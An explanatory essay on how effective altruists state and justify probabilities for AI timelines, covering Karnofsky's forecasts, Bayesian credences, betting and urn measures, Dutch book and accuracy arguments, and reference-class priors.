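# Credences and calibration in effective altruist forecasts of AI timelines

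## Probability statements about when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which a stated AI milestone arrives, usually with some probability left for "much later" or "never". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, published one in 2021 in *AI Timelines*. He defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and gave it a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covered later dates and the possibility that such AI never arrives.

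Karnofsky acknowledged that this was far from an ordinary forecast. Weather forecasts look days ahead and election forecasts months, but this one looked decades ahead, and Karnofsky had no track record on similar questions for outsiders to check. There was also less data to use. Election forecasters have hundreds of polls and know how well polls have predicted past elections, while someone forecasting transformative AI has to use intuition and guesswork even to decide which data matter. The future being forecast is also unfamiliar. World population can be plotted as it grows toward ten billion, but no yearly statistic measures how transformative AI has become. Karnofsky therefore looked for underlying quantities that do change regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, and compared this to measuring the temperature of a pan of water as it heats. When the water has gone from 70 to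 150 degrees Fahrenheit, nothing is bubbling yet, but a person with a thermometer can still predict that it will boil at 212.

The figures were Karnofsky's overall judgment from several lines of evidence that disagreed. A survey of AI researchers implied about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. A model of what it would cost to train an AI system as big as a human brain gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A third report deliberately considered little about AI beyond how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. There was no established body of experts on the question, and Karnofsky did not think AI researchers could fill that gap alone. He compared asking them when transformative AI will come to asking solar energy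 companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different activity from building things.

All of this dates from 2021. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected too little.

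Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for "full automation", meaning that he thinks it as likely as not by that year. This figure is not directly comparable with Karnofsky's 2060, which is for a different milestone. Still, Erdil was the more conservative forecaster in the debate, held in November 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gave about a 20% probability to an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) that produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

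### Why effective altruists forecast AI, and why in numbers

Effective altruism is a research field and a practical movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and act on them. Scholars at Oxford first formalized the idea, and according to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries have taken it up. They look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, because an extra person or dollar should achieve the most there. Some have chosen to work on malaria nets, and others on pandemics or factory farming. AI also became a focus because many of them think it could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly with very bad outcomes, while only a few thousand researchers work on making AI systems further human values.

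How much of this work to do now, and what kind, depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. Open Philanthropy wanted to estimate the timing to help it decide on grants, and Karnofsky's figures came out of that effort. The foundation's staff had already been stating probabilities for some years. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) explained that the foundation's grants depended on uncertain, subjective judgments, which staff often tried to express as probabilities. Examples included a 20% chance that a campaign it had supported would succeed and, from its work on the risks of advanced AI, a 10% chance that a particular sort of technology would appear within 20 years, a period that also ends in 2036, the first of Karnofsky's dates.

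The philosophical background is Bayesianism, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and has a rule for changing them when evidence comes in. Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* describes a practical version, fairly common among effective altruists and rationalists, in which people write down their best-guess probabilities and how much they value the outcomes, then use both to decide. Suppose travel insurance costs $10 and would pay back a $500 airfare. If the chance of using it is about 1%, it is worth about $5 and is not worth buying. "I probably won't need it" does not settle the question, because that would also be true at 5%, when the insurance would be worth $25. Karnofsky cautiously advocates this way of thinking, calling it an early-stage idea with little evidence so far that it works as a practical tool.

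The rationalist community, whose membership overlaps heavily with that of effective altruism, did much to spread the idea. It grew up around blogs, especially LessWrong, a site for discussing reasoning, cognitive biases and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

Psychology supplied a way to check the numbers, which the philosophy lacked. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, Tetlock, a psychologist, traces the work back to 1984 and the American argument over where the Soviet Union was heading. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was pushing the Soviet leadership into retrenchment, while conservatives thought the system could not change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both explained them fluently afterwards. Tetlock began to collect experts' predictions in advance, starting with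 specialists on the Soviet Union. His results, published in 2005, showed that experts were overconfident.

Around 2011 the work grew into large public tournaments, with funding from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Tetlock gives much of the credit to Jason Matheny of IARPA, "someone who is linked to the EA community". Contestants put probabilities on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone or what Russia would do in Crimea, and kept track of their scores. The best could tell a 55/45 bet from a 45/55 one, while the worst in effect answered only yes, no or maybe. Open Philanthropy adopted the methods. Muehlhauser reports that it commissioned software to train people to state their confidence accurately, and that its staff had begun to attach forecasts to their grants, including one to Tetlock.

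### The basic vocabulary

In probability theory, an event is something that either happens or does not, such as the 8:15 bus reaching the station by 8:40 on Monday. The description must be precise enough for two people to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. "The bus is late" is too vague because it leaves out how late.

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that measures how likely an event is. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, or 30%, the probability of no rain is 70%, because exactly one of the two must happen.

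Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't. A football team with a 75% chance of winning has odds of 3 to 1 in its favor. Odds can make a disagreement look larger or smaller than percentages do. Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 is odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's figure is better than 1 to 1, so their odds differ by more than a factor of four. Yet Patel reports that neither thought the gap was very large, since either number is high enough that the world needs a plan.

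A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens. Say it rains on 30 working days out of 100, and the bus is late on 12 of the wet days and 7 of the dry ones. The probability of a late bus given rain is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The probability of rain given a late bus is 12 out of 19, about 63%, and confusing the two is a common mistake. In symbols, for events A and B:

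P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives a way to calculate the probability of a chain of events. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes one that starts with a two-thirds probability of transformative AI this century. If that happens, Karnofsky sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon no longer be the main force in events. If that happens too, Karnofsky sees at least a 50% chance that whatever has become the main force will be able to create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Two thirds times a half times a half is one sixth, so anyone who accepts all three figures should assign the whole chain a probability of at least about 17%.

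Bayes' rule tells a person how far to move when evidence arrives. In terms of odds it is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose your neighbor is home one evening in four, so the odds that they are home are 1 to 3. You see a light in their window. The light is on during 90% of the evenings when they are home and, because of a timer, 15% of the evenings when they are away. The light is therefore six times as likely when they are home, so the odds become 6 to 3, and the probability that they are home rises from 25% to about 67%. If they were home three evenings in four, the same light would raise the probability to about 95%. The result depends on the starting probability, or prior, as well as the evidence. Few people who state AI timelines have worked them out this way.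 Karnofsky has not seen many cases of anyone explicitly using Bayes' rule for judgments of this sort, where the two probabilities of the evidence are hard to estimate.

The median is the middle value. If five journeys to work take 30, 32, 35, 40 and 120 minutes, the median is 35 minutes, but the average is over 51 because of the one long journey. If that journey had taken four hours, the average would be higher still and the median would be the same. Forecasters of AI have a good reason to prefer the median. Karnofsky's median year for transformative AI is about 2060, whether the third of the probability that lies beyond 2100 belongs to 2110, to the year 5000 or to never. An average would depend almost entirely on that choice. A median is easy to misread as a prediction that transformative AI will arrive in that year, but Karnofsky thought it about as likely to arrive after 2060 as by then.

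### Balls in an urn and events that happen once

Textbooks often introduce probability with an urn. It holds 100 balls, 30 of them red. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back, shakes the urn and draws again. After thousands of draws, close to 30% of them will have been red. A person who doubts the 30% can count the balls or look at the record of draws.

We cannot rerun the twenty-first century many times and count how often transformative AI arrives by 2060. Many people conclude that a probability for its arrival is meaningless. As Karnofsky describes their view, a figure of 20% requires either a record in which such things happened about one time in five or a rigorous model that yields it, and closing your eyes and thinking about the future is no substitute. The Bayesian answer is that the number measures how confident a person is, which can be found by asking what they would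 pay for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not.

Tetlock met the same complaint from people who said the tournament questions were about unique events and nobody could put probabilities on them. He replied that people with that attitude do not try, so they do not improve, while those who kept turning vague hunches into numbers and checking their scores tended to become the best forecasters. This is a good answer for questions like the one about Greece and the eurozone. Each question was unique, but the tournament had many of them and most closed fairly soon, so forecasters built up a record. It is a weaker answer for AI timelines, where the most important question is a single one that may stay open for decades.

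A reader may ask whether "about 50% by 2060", if it is not a frequency, is a fact about AI or a fact about Karnofsky. A reader may also ask what supports the number, since one of the reports behind it gave 13% for 2060 and someone had to decide how much that report should count. It is also hard to tell whether the number was a good one. If transformative AI arrived in 2045, that would not show that Karnofsky was right, because his forecast gave the opposite outcome the same probability. Older forecasts help less than one would hope. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past exercises that forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from their track record, partly because the forecasters had often been too vague to be judged right or wrong.

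## What it means to hold a credence

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a proposition a credence and put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A full statement of a credence includes whose it is, when they hold it, what proposition it concerns and what evidence they have. Karnofsky's "about 50% by 2060", for example, means that in 2021 he had a credence of about 0.5 that transformative AI would arrive by 2060, given the survey, the models and the other reports he had read by then. Somebody else could have read the same material and ended up at 0.3, and Karnofsky himself may have a different number today. The 2021 figure would still be a true report of what he thought at the time, although one of these credences might fit the evidence better than another.

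A credence, unlike an outright belief, can be more or less accurate. Suppose a person believes outright that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, will arrive by 2040. They are either right or wrong, and if they are wrong, how far off they were doesn't matter. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, calls this a "miss is as good as a mile" standard and contrasts it with credences, for which "closeness counts". If AGI arrives in 2038, a credence of 0.9 that it would arrive by 2040 was closer to the truth than a credence of 0.6, which was closer than one of 0.2.

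A chance, unlike a credence, is a feature of the world. Say you know that a coin is weighted to land on one side 70% of the time, but you don't know which side. Your credence in heads should be 50%, even though you know that the chance of heads is either 30% or 70%. Similarly, someone can have a 50% credence in AGI by 2040 without believing that the chance of it is 50%. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who did much to develop the theory of credences, went further. According to Berkovitz, a philosopher of science, de Finetti thought that no objective kind of probability made sense, so a credence could not be a guess about one. One can use credences without accepting this view.

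People also confuse credences with frequencies and with the output of models. If a bus was late on 19 of the last 100 working days, the frequency is 19%. Hearing that tomorrow's driver is ill doesn't change that frequency, but it should raise your credence that the bus will be late tomorrow. A model's output depends on its assumptions, and a credence has to allow for the possibility that those assumptions are false. The cost model that Karnofsky used gave about 80% for transformative AI by 2100. If you are 70% confident that the model is roughly right, and would say 20% if it is not, your credence should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

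### A credence as a fair price

One way to tell whether a person's credence is 0.3 or 0.4 is to look at the bets they would accept. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) also tied credences to bets. Take the $100 ticket again, this time for rain tomorrow. A person with a 30% credence in rain expects it to pay 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $0, or $30 on average, so they should want to buy it at any lower price and sell it at any higher one. The betting account defines the credence by this price, so having a 30% credence in rain just is treating $30 as the fair price for the ticket.

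In the lecture notes *Probabilism*, Schwarz compares measuring a credence to weighing an object. We say that a lump of iron has a mass of 2 kilograms because it balances two copies of a standard kilogram, not because we find that number in the iron. On the betting account, the price of a ticket similarly measures the strength of a belief.

Schwarz nonetheless rejects the account as a definition. Most people value a second million less than the first, so what they will pay for a bet depends on their wealth as well as their confidence. Buying a bet can also affect whether it wins. Schwarz is quite confident of buying no bets today, but would be foolish to pay close to £1 for a bet that pays £1 if that prediction is true, because buying the bet would make the prediction false.

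AI adds a worse problem, since its arrival could change what money is worth. Imagine three people who are all 60% confident of AGI by 2040, and offer each of them a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. One expects a dollar to matter as much to them in a world with AGI as in a world without it. Another expects it to matter a tenth as much, because AGI will make nearly everything cheap. A third expects to lose their job to AGI, and thinks a dollar will then matter ten times as much. If w is the worth of a dollar with AGI relative to a dollar without it, the fair price p is the one at which the possible gain balances the possible loss:

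0.6 × w × (100 − p) = 0.4 × p

The three fair prices are $60, about $13 and about $94. An observer who inferred credences from these prices would conclude that the three people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, even though their credences are the same. For someone who thinks AGI would kill everyone, w is zero, so the fair price is also zero, however confident they are that AGI will arrive.

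### Paying in advance

One way to bet on the end of the world is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI, meaning AI outside human control and indifferent to human values, has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can use the money before any catastrophe, and neither of them has to collect after one.

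The bet is still a poor measure of Yudkowsky's credence. Someone on his side who values a dollar in 2017 and an inflation-adjusted dollar in 2030 equally breaks even at a credence of 50%, because they gain $100 for certain and lose $200 half the time. Someone who discounts future money by 5.5% a year breaks even at a credence of zero, since $100 growing at that rate doubles in 13 years. Caplan (2017) recognized this and described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. A $100 bank loan at 3% above inflation would be cheaper, costing about $147 to repay by 2030, and would also go unpaid if everyone were dead. Yudkowsky replied that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and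 had jokingly wondered what good he could get out of Caplan's winning streak.

Caplan has since made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Caplan (2026) notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the money now doubles in under four years. That is a real interest rate of more than 18%, so an ordinary wish to borrow explains much less of why Colbourn took the bet than it did for Yudkowsky. Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks that anyone who took the view seriously would. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years, but a weaker one to someone who puts the probability at 20%, since they would expect an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

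A bet works better when either outcome leaves people alive and money useful. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet on the size of the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky expects to gain if his credence that he will win is above one in six, about 17%, and Caplan expects to gain if his own credence in that outcome is below one in six. Here too the dollars may not be equally valuable, since Karnofsky would collect in a world that was either far richer or far poorer. The bet also gives only a bound on Karnofsky's credence, since he could accept the same terms at 20% or at 90%.

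### Comparing with an urn

Another fix is to leave out money. A forecaster can return to the urn with 30 red balls out of 100 and ask whether they are more confident that AGI will arrive by 2040 or that a ball drawn at random will be red. If they choose AGI, they replace some of the other balls with red ones and compare again. If they are equally confident in both at 60 red balls, their credence in AGI by 2040 is 60%. Adding a prize would bring back the earlier problem, because the forecaster would collect on AGI only in a world with AGI but could collect on a red ball with or without it.

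This relies on an idea that Schwarz traces to de Finetti, that comparisons of confidence are more basic than numerical probabilities. De Finetti listed conditions that such comparisons should meet. For instance, if you are more confident of AGI in the 2030s than in the 2040s, you should also be more confident of "the 2030s or the 2050s" than of "the 2040s or the 2050s". Mathematicians have proved that if your comparisons meet a few conditions like this and one further, very complicated one, exactly one assignment of probabilities fits them. The urn then provides a scale for measuring your confidence.

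The method is demanding because it requires people to compare any two propositions, and many people couldn't give an answer when the urn holds anywhere between 35 and 60 red balls. Some philosophers represent such a person with a set of probabilities instead of one. But the urn is still the better way to ask about AI, because the answer doesn't depend on what a dollar will buy after AGI.

### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

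Nothing so far prevents someone from having a credence of 60% that AGI will arrive by 2040 and 50% that it won't. The view that this is irrational is known as probabilism. It has three requirements:

- Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
- Anything that is logically certain gets 1.
- If two things cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

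AGI either will or won't arrive by 2040, so the two credences should add up to 100%, and here they add up to 110%.

Ramsey and de Finetti used bets to argue for the rules. The person with credences of 60% and 50% regards $60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040, and $50 as a fair price for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay $110 and get back $100, because exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose $10 whatever happens with AI. Gamblers call a set of bets a book, and a set that is certain to lose a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a smaller example, in which credences of 51% in a claim and 51% in its negation cost the bettor two cents for each dollar of payout.

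Credences over a spread of dates can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose a person gives 40% to AGI in the 2030s, 20% to the 2040s and only 50% to "the 2030s or the 2040s". If a winning ticket pays $100, they will sell a ticket on the two decades together for $50 and buy separate tickets on each for $40 and $20. The separate tickets together pay exactly what the combined one does, so the person loses $10 whatever happens. Anyone who breaks any of the rules of probability is open to some set of bets like this. Someone who follows the rules is safe, because they consider each bet they accept at least fair on average and so must think the same of all the bets together, which they could not if the bets were certain to lose money.

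One objection is that losing money is a practical misfortune and may not show whether a belief is reasonable. Schwarz imagines a Frenchman who richly rewards people whose credences break the rules. His rewards would make breaking the rules profitable but no more rational. Real people also do not buy every ticket at a price equal to its average payoff, and they are especially unlikely to do so with tickets on AGI.

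Schwarz answers by imagining a twin who has the same credences as the person but wants only money, values every dollar equally and always does what looks best on average. The twin will buy the losing set of tickets, which is irrational for someone who wants only money. The twin's desires are odd but consistent, and the twin acts on them correctly, so the fault must be in the credences, which the original person shares. This answers the worry about money after AGI, because that worry doesn't apply to the twin. But the argument still assumes that someone who would pay $60 for one ticket alone and $50 for the other alone should be willing to buy both at those prices. A sensible person might buy one and then refuse the other. Requiring the separate prices to add up is already quite close to requiring the rule for adding probabilities.

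Joyce wanted an argument that didn't rely on bets. Accurate credences are high for true propositions and low for false ones, so one can measure how far a set of credences is from the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score means the credences are more accurate.

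| Credence in AGI by 2040 / in no AGI by 2040 | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 50% | 0.2050 | 0.3050 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 1% / 99% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |

Taking five points off each credence makes the person more accurate whether or not AGI arrives, and they can know this without knowing anything about AI. De Finetti proved that, for scores of this type, every set of credences that breaks the rules of probability has an alternative that follows them and is more accurate in every possible case. Joyce extended the result to any measure of accuracy that satisfies a short list of conditions, and argued that a person who cares about the truth should obey the rules even if no one ever offers them a bet.

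The argument depends heavily on those conditions. If we average the plain gaps instead of their squares, the person with 60% and 50% scores 0.45 if AGI arrives and 0.55 if it doesn't. The person with 55% and 45% gets the same scores, and no pair that follows the rules does better in both cases. So the argument works only if there is a reason to square the gaps or do something similar. Joyce thought that an earlier argument built on the Brier score begged the question, and he offered the conditions as independent requirements of rationality. But a critic can ask whether anyone who didn't already accept the rules would accept the conditions.

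Both arguments leave a great deal open, as the last line of the table shows. A person with credences of 1% and 99% obeys every rule and is not vulnerable to a Dutch book. But if AGI arrives in 2035, that person will have been far less accurate than someone with the incoherent pair 60% and 50%. The rules determine which credences can go together at one time, but not which of the permitted combinations fits the evidence. Whether a person's credences should also cohere from one year to the next requires a separate argument.

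### Whether anyone has these numbers

Most members of the public have never had a credence in AGI by 2040. Some would still give a number if asked, but they would probably be forming it on the spot rather than recalling it.

Joyce calls it a "useful fiction" that a person has a definite credence in every proposition, and says the idea is absurd in any realistic case. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to found the modern theory, warned that it "describes ideally consistent behaviour and ought not, therefore, be taken too literally". *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, 2021) uses this remark as its epigraph. In 1929 Ramsey wrote *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript to his "Truth and Probability". According to its abstract, the postscript replaces the psychological reading of credences with a condition of consistency on how people act.

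Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* has a good example of how people hold credences as ranges. Karnofsky considers whether fully self-driving cars will be commercially available by 2030, and imagines a ticket that pays $100 if they are. He would never pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, which puts his credence between 20% and 80%. If he had to name one number, he would start with 50%, the middle of the range. He would have turned down those trades even before he worked out the limits, but he more or less admits that he made up the 50% on request. He could narrow the range with some research.

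The probability a person states can differ from what they believe. Karnofsky describes "modesty probabilities", where somebody feels that a thing is almost impossible but says 1% or 10% because they don't trust themselves to go lower. A 10% for AGI within two years might mean that the speaker has weighed some evidence for it, or only that they would be embarrassed to say 0.1%. A bet helps to tell these apart. Someone who says 10% but would not pay $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives within two years, even after allowing for what money might be worth then, does not have a credence of 10%.

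When someone says "50% by 2040", the number is usually a rough summary of their opinion, put together for the occasion. It isn't arbitrary, because it can be nearly right or badly wrong, like a rounded estimate of a distance or a price.

### Explicit numbers as a practice

Karnofsky defends writing such numbers down on practical grounds. The ideal behind the Bayesian mindset is expected utility maximization, which means settling every decision the way the travel insurance example does. A large family of theorems supports this ideal by showing that anyone who doesn't act as if they were following it will be inconsistent or self-defeating in some way. People could act this way without doing the calculations, just as most people eat roughly the same number of calories each day without counting them. Karnofsky thinks that real people fall short even of this, and that they often do fine.

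Karnofsky hopes that using numbers will make arguments clearer. He quotes members of Congress debating a spending bill, one talking about families in need and the other about the wages of future generations. A listener can't tell, he notes, whether they disagree about what the bill would do or about whose welfare matters more. If they had given probabilities for its effects, the listener could tell, and could check later who had been right. Karnofsky also says the habit of giving probabilities has changed how he thinks. He almost never rules out a possibility that someone else is arguing for, and he never plans entirely around the outcome he finds most likely.

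Karnofsky believes that the mindset has sometimes led him and others to give too little weight to knowledge that is hard to turn into a prediction, such as a sense that a sharp and hard-working person will do something good if you support them, or that an organization with an unusual reporting structure will run into some kind of trouble. He regards the mindset as an interesting experiment and warns against mistaking it for the correct way to make decisions.

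A more ambitious defender might say that an ideal reasoner has exact credences, so the rest of us should get as close to that as we can. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo mocks this advice with a dialogue in which Alice, who takes things literally, asks Bob how to be more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should consider every far-fetched hypothesis, and Bob says no, because she has limited time. When it occurs to her that the universe might contain exactly a googolplex of atoms, she asks whether the thought counts as evidence, since a higher power might have planted it. Bob tells her to use common sense. She asks whether each of her hypotheses should at least describe the whole universe, as an ideal reasoner's would, and he says that is far too hard for a human. Bob's advice is good every time, but none of it comes from the theory. Ngo objects that the theory's suggestive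 vocabulary hides how much we rely on intuition.

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, concludes that imitating an ideal reasoner need not bring a limited one closer to the ideal. It borrows from economics the theory of the second best, according to which, when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may not be the next best thing. For example, the muddled forecaster with 60% and 50% can satisfy the rules by lowering either number. If their evidence supports 60% for AGI and they cut that one to 50%, they become consistent but end up with a worse opinion about AI. Even saying how close someone is to the ideal can be difficult. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, argues that a fair comparison needs an ideal counterpart with the same information as the real person, and that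 sometimes there can't be one. A person may know, for instance, that they often make mistakes in arithmetic, and no ideal reasoner could know that about themselves.

The Violet Hour essay's main example is a person who sits down to play poker without knowing the rules, what is in a deck or even what a card game is. They could assign probabilities to whatever they imagine might be going on and pick the action with the best expected result, but they would do much better to ask how the game works. The essay quotes a counterargument from a fellow effective altruist, who says that we have to decide somehow, that we already weigh likelihoods and stakes in a vague way, and that making the probabilities explicit puts useful pressure on our thinking. The essay finds this argument appealing but thinks it assumes that we already know what game we are playing.

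People who compare credences about AI timelines may not share a picture of the future. When Yudkowsky criticized the brain-based cost model that Karnofsky had used, he rejected the whole framework instead of proposing a different value for one of its inputs, because he denied that anyone knows what a given amount of computation will produce. When two people disagree like that, exchanging percentages can make it look as if they differ only over a number.

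This is a strong objection to defending the practice by citing the theorems. It is weaker against Karnofsky, who himself sees a large gulf between the theory and the practice and rests his case on the benefits. The essay's position is not far from his. It argues that the wider world should use more explicit probabilities and effective altruists somewhat fewer. It accepts good forecasters' probabilities about wars in the near future, because they have a record and because whatever drove past leaders to war is likely to do so again. For AGI, the essay first calls for an explanation of how it is supposed to come about, which "50% by 2040" alone does not provide. Karnofsky did better, because he published summaries of the reports behind his figures, and a reader who agrees with Yudkowsky about the cost model can see what to reject.

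## How evidence supports a credence

Karnofsky's readers can look up the reports behind his 50% credence, but they still have to judge how much confidence those reports justify. Bayesians start from the rule that people should condition on all of their evidence.

When you condition on something you have learned, your new credence in a claim is the credence you already had in it on the supposition that what you learned was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this into two stages. First, you see the light in your neighbor's window, and your credence that it is on goes to 1 without inference. You then use what you already believed about the light and your neighbor's habits to infer a new credence that they are home, about 67% in the earlier example.

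A credence should take into account all the evidence you have, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. Suppose you also notice that the neighbor's driveway is empty, as it is on 10% of the evenings when they are home and 90% of the evenings when they are away. If the car and the light are otherwise unrelated, the odds that they are home change from 6:3 to 6:27, a probability of about 18%. A credence of 67% is right for someone who knows only about the light, but it is wrong if you have also seen the driveway, because the arithmetic behind it, though correct, leaves out some of your evidence.

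A person's evidence includes how they obtained it. Someone who follows an account that posts only AI's successes will see many of them whether AGI is five years away or fifty, so each post should change their credence less than the same result on a test chosen in advance.

### When informed people give 10% and 60%

Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same material about AI, but Ana gives AGI by 2040 a 10% probability and Ben gives it 60%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 3 to 2, which differ by a factor of 13.5. If they agree on how probable each piece of evidence would be with and without AGI by 2040, each piece multiplies both people's odds by the same number and leaves that factor unchanged. Their prior odds must therefore have differed by a factor of 13.5 before they read anything.

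Bayesians disagree about whether this is acceptable. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this dispute the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians, such as de Finetti, permit any prior that obeys the rules of probability, so they think Ana and Ben can both be rational. Strong enough evidence would still bring their percentages together. A discovery 100 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't would raise Ana's credence to about 92% and Ben's to over 99%. But evidence that strong may not turn up in time to be useful.

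Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence fixes, or nearly fixes, the right credence, so at least one of the two has misjudged the evidence even if both are consistent. They then have to explain how the evidence does this. An old proposal is to treat possibilities as equally probable when you have no reason to favor any of them. If the possibilities are "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040", this gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 50%. If they are "by 2040", "in the 2040s", "in the 2050s", "later" and "never", it gives 20%, and the proposal doesn't specify which list to use.

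Many people who argue about timelines seem to hold something in between. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, gave 50% to transformative AI by 2060 but could sympathize with anyone between 25% and 75%. He would have trouble understanding the view of someone outside that range. By this standard, 60% is a reasonable difference of opinion, while 10% needs explaining. Where such a range should end is a matter of judgment, but it matters to have one because, on a purely subjective view, a person who gives 0.001% and stays consistent is beyond criticism, and "given their evidence" hardly restricts what they may believe.

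### Which past cases to compare AGI with

A natural way to get a starting number is to count how often the event happened in similar cases. The bus in the earlier example was late on 19 of 100 working days, including 12 of the 30 wet ones. Suppose it was also late on 2 of the 20 Mondays. If tomorrow is a wet Monday, the estimated chance of a late bus could be 19%, 40% or 10%, depending on which days you count. Wet Mondays would be the best match, but there may have been only four of them, which is too few to give a reliable estimate.

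Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every main account of probability, including the view that probabilities are credences, and *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point. Calling a probability a credence does not remove the difficulty, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain it. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when statisticians predict many cases at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case, and some people deny that it has any usable reference class.

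Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried several reference classes for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Davidson listed 11 of these, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because the list included only successes, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to about 1 in 300 in the first year. A more optimistic reading gave a first-year chance of 1 in 50.

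One could also class AGI with technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed there had been two of these and concluded that the first-year chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130. One could instead treat AGI as a hard intellectual problem, like a notable mathematical conjecture. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year.

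Davidson had the best data for the conjectures but thought them the least informative about AGI. He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant, but had only a short list of them that he had compiled himself. He combined the classes without a formula and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

### Counting the years since 1956

Davidson's report gives the lowest figures Karnofsky considered, including the 8% by 2036. It treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as a trial that could have produced AGI. All 64 trials up to the end of 2020 failed.

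If nobody has managed something yet, dividing successes by trials gives it a probability of zero, which cannot be right. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of success in the next year after 64 failures is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is 20%.

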